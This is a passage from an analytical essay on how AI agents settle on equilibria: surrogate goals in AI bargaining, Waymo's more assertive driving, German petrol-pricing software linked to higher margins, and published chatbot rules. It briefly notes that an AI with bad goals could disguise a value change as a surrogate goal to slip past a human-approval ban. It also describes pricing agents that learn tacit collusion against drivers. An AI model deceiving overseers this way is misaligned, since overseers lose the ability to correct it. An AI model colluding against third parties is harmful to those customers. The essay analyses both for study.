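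This works only if the players can make binding promises and pay large sums, and if the sale doesn't change how they play. The buyer must also be unable to influence the players, because it profits when both dare.

### Which improvement, and who commits first

A game can have several safe Pareto improvements, some better for one side than the other, so the players must choose one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared methods on random games. They found that allowing payments made improvements more common but tended to make choosing among them harder, because payments can move gains from one player to another.

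DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), adds that an agent may bargain more aggressively once it expects failure to do little harm, much as insurance can encourage carelessness. Others who foresee this may refuse to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) offers one solution, in which programs renegotiate whenever their original choices would lead to a wasteful outcome. According to DiGiovanni, each agent then prefers to take part and ends up no worse off than if it had conceded everything the others demanded. But the proof assumes that agents commit independently and can check how each other's programs would have responded to different offers, which present-day language models don't guarantee.

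Developers could also rule out these arrangements by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a strict ban on an AI changing its values without human approval. In a war that had killed everyone able to give approval, the ban could stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult people. The exception would need to be narrow, because an AI with bad goals could otherwise present any change in its values as a surrogate goal.

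## Evidence from deployed systems: roads, prices and published rules

Outside the laboratory, machines already take part in games with more than one stable outcome. Waymo has made its driverless cars more assertive after years of unusually deferential driving. Margins at German petrol stations rose where both competing stations appear to have used pricing software. AI companies and lawmakers have published rules for chatbots, but there is much less evidence that these rules change what people expect.

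### Why a car that always yields may lose its turn

On most streets today, pedestrians let cars go first even where the law gives pedestrians priority, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyze what happens when the car is driverless. Such a car is never drunk or distracted, so a pedestrian who leaves it enough room to brake can cross whenever they like.

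Under the payoffs in the first section's street-crossing example, a pedestrian should cross only if the chance that the car will yield is above 11/12. A pedestrian who thinks one driver in ten won't stop should therefore wait, but the same pedestrian, with the same payoffs, should cross if they know the car will stop.

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagines Manhattan in 2050, gridlocked because people walk into the road at will. Driverless cars might also cut in front of each other, since the other car could be relied on to brake. More people might walk or cycle, so the outcome wouldn't be bad for everyone. In HERE's *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?*, Millard-Ball says the model is "certainly not a prediction", since several outcomes are possible.

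One condition is that pedestrians can tell which cars are driverless. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that people who can't recognise driverless cars may keep waiting while those cars are still rare. Suppose human drivers stop for half the pedestrians who step out, and driverless cars stop for all of them. Stepping out is then worthwhile in front of even the first driverless car if pedestrians can recognise it, but only once more than five sixths of cars are driverless if they can't. Waymo's cars are easy to recognise by the dome of sensors on the roof.

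### How people behave around driverless cars

The most detailed measurements are of drivers rather than pedestrians. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 short recordings from Waymo's cars for moments when a human driver changed lanes just in front of another vehicle. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human-driven vehicle. The difference was almost as large among vehicles travelling at 40 to 65 km/h.

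The two distributions overlap a great deal. If you pick one lane change of each kind at random, the gap in front of the Waymo is smaller about 57% of the time. But gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of Waymos, at 9% compared with 14%.

The recordings are good evidence that people drive differently around Waymos, but weak evidence that people exploit them. Drivers may be taking advantage of a car that they know will brake, or they may have learned that its smooth braking makes a smaller gap safe. Alhuraish and colleagues consider both explanations and add that Waymos may leave more room for others to move into. Speed could also explain part of the difference, because a car that is pulling away needs less room. Drivers who moved in front of a Waymo were typically going about 7 km/h faster than it was, compared with 4 km/h faster for those who moved in front of a human driver. The comparison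 at similar speeds did not adjust for how much faster the car moving in was going. The recordings also can't show whether drivers had noticed that the car was a Waymo.

InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* describes a driver who goes first at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, because she expects the Waymo to wait. One driver's account doesn't show how common this is.

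Evidence about pedestrians is mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) reviews a questionnaire in which 493 people in Australia said they would be more willing to make a risky crossing in front of a driverless car than a human-driven one. But in a simulation it also reviews, 60 people in France hesitated longer before crossing in front of driverless cars. The questionnaire measured intentions and the simulation carried no danger, so neither shows what people do on real streets after months of sharing them with driverless cars.

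### Waymo's more assertive driving

At a four-way stop, drivers who arrive together must work out who goes first. Early Waymos always let the other driver go, according to the reporter Katherine Bindley in WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). Now a Waymo that arrives first is more likely to go first.

Waymo made the change deliberately. Chris Ludwick, a product director at the company, said in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) that it had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that the company needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. Another director, David Margines, gave a different reason in SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), arguing that an assertive car is more predictable because it does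 what people expect of other drivers.

Research on real traffic gives Margines's argument some support. *Walking with Robots* (2026) cites video analysis of driverless cars that seem to be waiting for another car but start moving just as it does. Both then stop, and it is unclear which should go. A car that shows caution by hesitating can therefore be hard to predict.

Waymo's reasons are consistent with Millard-Ball's model, in which a car that always yields loses time. But neither director said that people had been exploiting the cars, and a passive car could hold up traffic even if everyone around it were polite.

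The crossing payoffs also show who gains from the change. If the car always yields and the other road user always goes, the car's passengers get 1 and the other road user gets 3. If whoever arrives first goes, and each arrives first half the time, both average 2. The total is 4 either way, so in this simple model Waymo's passengers gain exactly what other road users lose. The change benefits people overall only if it also prevents stand-offs or shortens the queue behind the car, as Waymo's argument implies.

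Waymos did not always yield to pedestrians even before these reports. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that in one week the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen failing to stop at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. Waymo replied that its software predicts whether a pedestrian will cross. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?*, the company added that a car might not stop if the cars beside it don't. Such a policy follows local custom, much as the Diplomacy agents penalized for straying from human play did. It also helps preserve that custom where human drivers ignore the law.

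The safety researcher Phil Koopman proposed the opposite to Fowler, that Waymos should stop conspicuously, which might encourage human drivers to do the same. The cars would be committed players trying to establish a better convention. But a pedestrian who trusts the stopped Waymo may walk into the path of a human driver in the next lane. In the French simulation, people accepted smaller gaps in the far lane's traffic when a driverless car had given way in the near lane. Koopman's proposal could therefore cause injuries before enough human drivers changed their habits.

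A car that doesn't always yield can still be predictable if it signals when it will. Waymo (2024) says that a display on the roof dome shows pedestrians that the car is yielding. People can rely on this signal only if the car then stays stopped long enough for them to cross. One man told Bindley that a Waymo had started accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. This surprised him because an update had changed the cars' policy and he still expected the old behavior. He concluded that the company had made the cars more aggressive.

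### What the safety record can show

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that documented hundreds of alleged incidents, including failures to yield to pedestrians. Waymo replied that these were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. The list of incidents doesn't establish that the more assertive software is to blame, because it can't show whether the cars yield less often than before. That would also require knowing how often they met a pedestrian and did yield.

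School buses show why the cause matters. US drivers must stop for a bus that is flashing red lights and has its stop arm out, but Waymos repeatedly drove past such buses, often after slowing or stopping. Waymo updated its software on 17 November 2025 and said it believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. The school district in Austin reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made the fix, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator opened a new investigation covering 2,895 vehicles in November 2026. Most of the incidents had happened after the update.

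Assertive driving was not the immediate cause in at least one case of a Waymo passing a school bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, describes a Waymo in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car sent a remote worker a prompt to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers passed the same bus. The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

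*Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (Streetsblog SF, 2026) reports a study in which Waymos had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. The cities may differ in which crashes get reported, so San Francisco's smaller advantage doesn't show that assertive driving is dangerous. Low crash rates also don't show that people and cars have settled on a good convention, because crashes would be rare too if pedestrians had learned to stay out of the cars' way. Researchers would need to count who yields at the same crossings before and after a software update, ideally while some cars still ran the old version, to separate these possibilities.

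### Petrol prices in Germany

Sellers can also settle on an equilibrium that benefits them at their customers' expense. In 2017, software that sets prices automatically became widely available to German petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied how the software affected their margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays.

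Nobody had published a list of the stations that used the software, so the researchers inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how each one set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widely available. A station might adopt the software because local conditions already favoured higher margins, which would make the software look more effective than it was. To reduce this problem, the researchers estimated the software's effect using adoption decisions made at each brand's headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station.

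The working-paper version by Assad gives these results:

| Market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| Station with no local competitor | none found |
| Stations with competitors | up 9% |
| Two stations, one adopts | none found |
| Two stations, both adopt | up 28% |

These are changes in margins, not in the price at the pump. If a station earned 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add about 2 cents.

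Margins rose only at stations with competitors, and in two-station markets only when both stations adopted the software. This is evidence against some explanations other than weaker competition. If the software only forecast demand better or cut costs, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors. If it gave one station an advantage over its rival, margins should have changed when only one of them adopted it.

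The study does not show how the software weakened competition. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), by two of the study's researchers, discusses the possibility that competitors who buy from the same supplier coordinate through it. Researchers can't easily tell from prices alone whether this happened or whether two independent programs learned not to undercut each other. The study's researchers also inferred adoption from pricing patterns, so they may have misclassified some stations. A brand that bought software might also have changed other policies at the same time.

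### How software can keep prices high without an agreement

Suppose two stations each choose a high or a low price. Their hourly profits in euros are:

| | High price | Low price |
|---|---|---|
| High price | 10, 10 | 2, 15 |
| Low price | 15, 2 | 6, 6 |

If the stations set prices only once, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both charge the low price. But stations compete every day, and the profit from a price cut depends on how soon the competitor responds. If the competitor takes 24 hours to match the cut, the station that cut first gains €120, then loses €4 for every hour that both prices stay low. The cut is therefore profitable unless low prices last more than 30 hours. If the competitor's software matches the cut within an hour, the gain is only €5, and 75 minutes of low prices cancel it.

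A program that tries different prices and keeps the most profitable ones can learn to avoid price cuts without being told to collude, because each time it cuts its price, the other program follows and profits fall. Raising prices is also less risky when the other program responds quickly. A station that raises its price first loses €4 an hour until the other follows, so it loses €96 if that takes a day but only €4 if it takes an hour.

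This would explain why both stations need the software to sustain high prices. If only one has it, that station can still undercut its slower competitor for a whole day, so high prices are not stable. Low prices remain an equilibrium even when both have it, so fast software makes high prices easier to sustain but does not guarantee them.

For the two stations, high prices are the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Researchers who scored only the stations' profits would count this as successful cooperation, as Tewolde and colleagues did in their price-cutting game. Drivers buying petrol have no move in the game, so making the sellers' agents more trusting or considerate towards each other would only hurt the drivers.

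A lawmaker who wants the low-price equilibrium has to make undercutting worthwhile again. In the example, a rule that made a station wait a day before matching a competitor's cut would restore the gain of €120. Banning explicit agreements would not help if there were none. But if a common supplier coordinates the prices, a ban on sharing competitors' data through that supplier might be enough.

### Published rules for chatbots

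Drivers learned how Waymos behave by encountering them on the road. The companies that make the major chatbots also publish descriptions of how their models should behave, which could in principle give people accurate expectations before they use the product.

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026. The company told Fortune (2026) that it wants its models to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules", so that they can use good judgment in new situations. This may well make the models behave better, but it also makes them harder to predict. A pedestrian who knows only that a car uses good judgment can't work out whether to cross, as they could if they knew it always stopped.

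OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from businesses that build products with its models, and ranks those businesses' instructions above users' instructions. Businesses and users can change many of the defaults, so two products built on the same model may behave quite differently within the limits the Model Spec sets.

A chatbot's behaviour depends largely on its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user's first message. Lawfare points out that Anthropic publishes these prompts for Claude while other developers keep theirs private, and that prompts can change rapidly. A user who has read every published rule might still not know which instructions are in force on a given day.

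Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty applies from 2 August 2026.

Telling people that the other party is a machine helps them choose a best reply only if they already have accurate expectations of that machine. Otherwise, they fall back on what they believe about AI in general, which may be why disclosure reduced cooperation in some laboratory experiments. Disclosure can also make the machine easier to exploit, as recognising a driverless car does in Millard-Ball's model. These effects don't justify hiding the machine, since people have other interests in knowing whom they are dealing with. But a company that must disclose its machine has more reason to make it hard to exploit.

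### Whether people know the rules and models follow them

A published rule can serve as a focal point only if people know it and the model follows it. Few people are likely to read all of Claude's constitution. According to *Claude's new constitution*, it is over 35,000 tokens long. That is roughly 26,000 English words, which would take an ordinary reader nearly two hours.

How many people must know a rule depends on the game. If a model always follows a rule, a user can benefit from knowing it even if nobody else does. But if the rule is meant to coordinate users with one another, they must also expect each other to know it. For example, a company might be willing to rely on AI agents for its contracts only if it expects its trading partners to do the same. One lawyer spending two hours reading the rules would not create that expectation, but showing a short rule on every screen might.

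Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, and promises to report departures in the system cards it publishes about each model. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's mainline production models, not every model it uses internally or for research.

How reliably a model must follow a rule depends on the user's belief threshold. Following it in 90% of cases is enough for a user who needs to be two-thirds sure that the model will comply, as in the stag hunt, but not for one who needs to be 11/12 (about 92%) sure, as at the crossing.

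Waymo said that its update had solved the problem with school buses. The school district could check this claim by counting violations, because many buses carry cameras that record every vehicle passing an extended stop arm. Chatbots are harder to check because most conversations are private, and a user who gets a bad answer often can't tell whether the model broke a rule or applied a principle in an unexpected way. Outsiders would need to test the deployed product repeatedly, including after updates, against rules specific enough that violations are clear.

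Even if Claude followed its published constitution perfectly, that would not show that publishing it had any effect. Anthropic also trains Claude on the constitution, so the model might behave the same way if the document were secret, and users might learn what to expect by using it. A fair test would give two groups of users the same model and show the rules to only one group. If the group that saw the rules relied on the model more than the other group when it was trustworthy, and less when it was not, the published rules would have changed expectations in a way that helped people.
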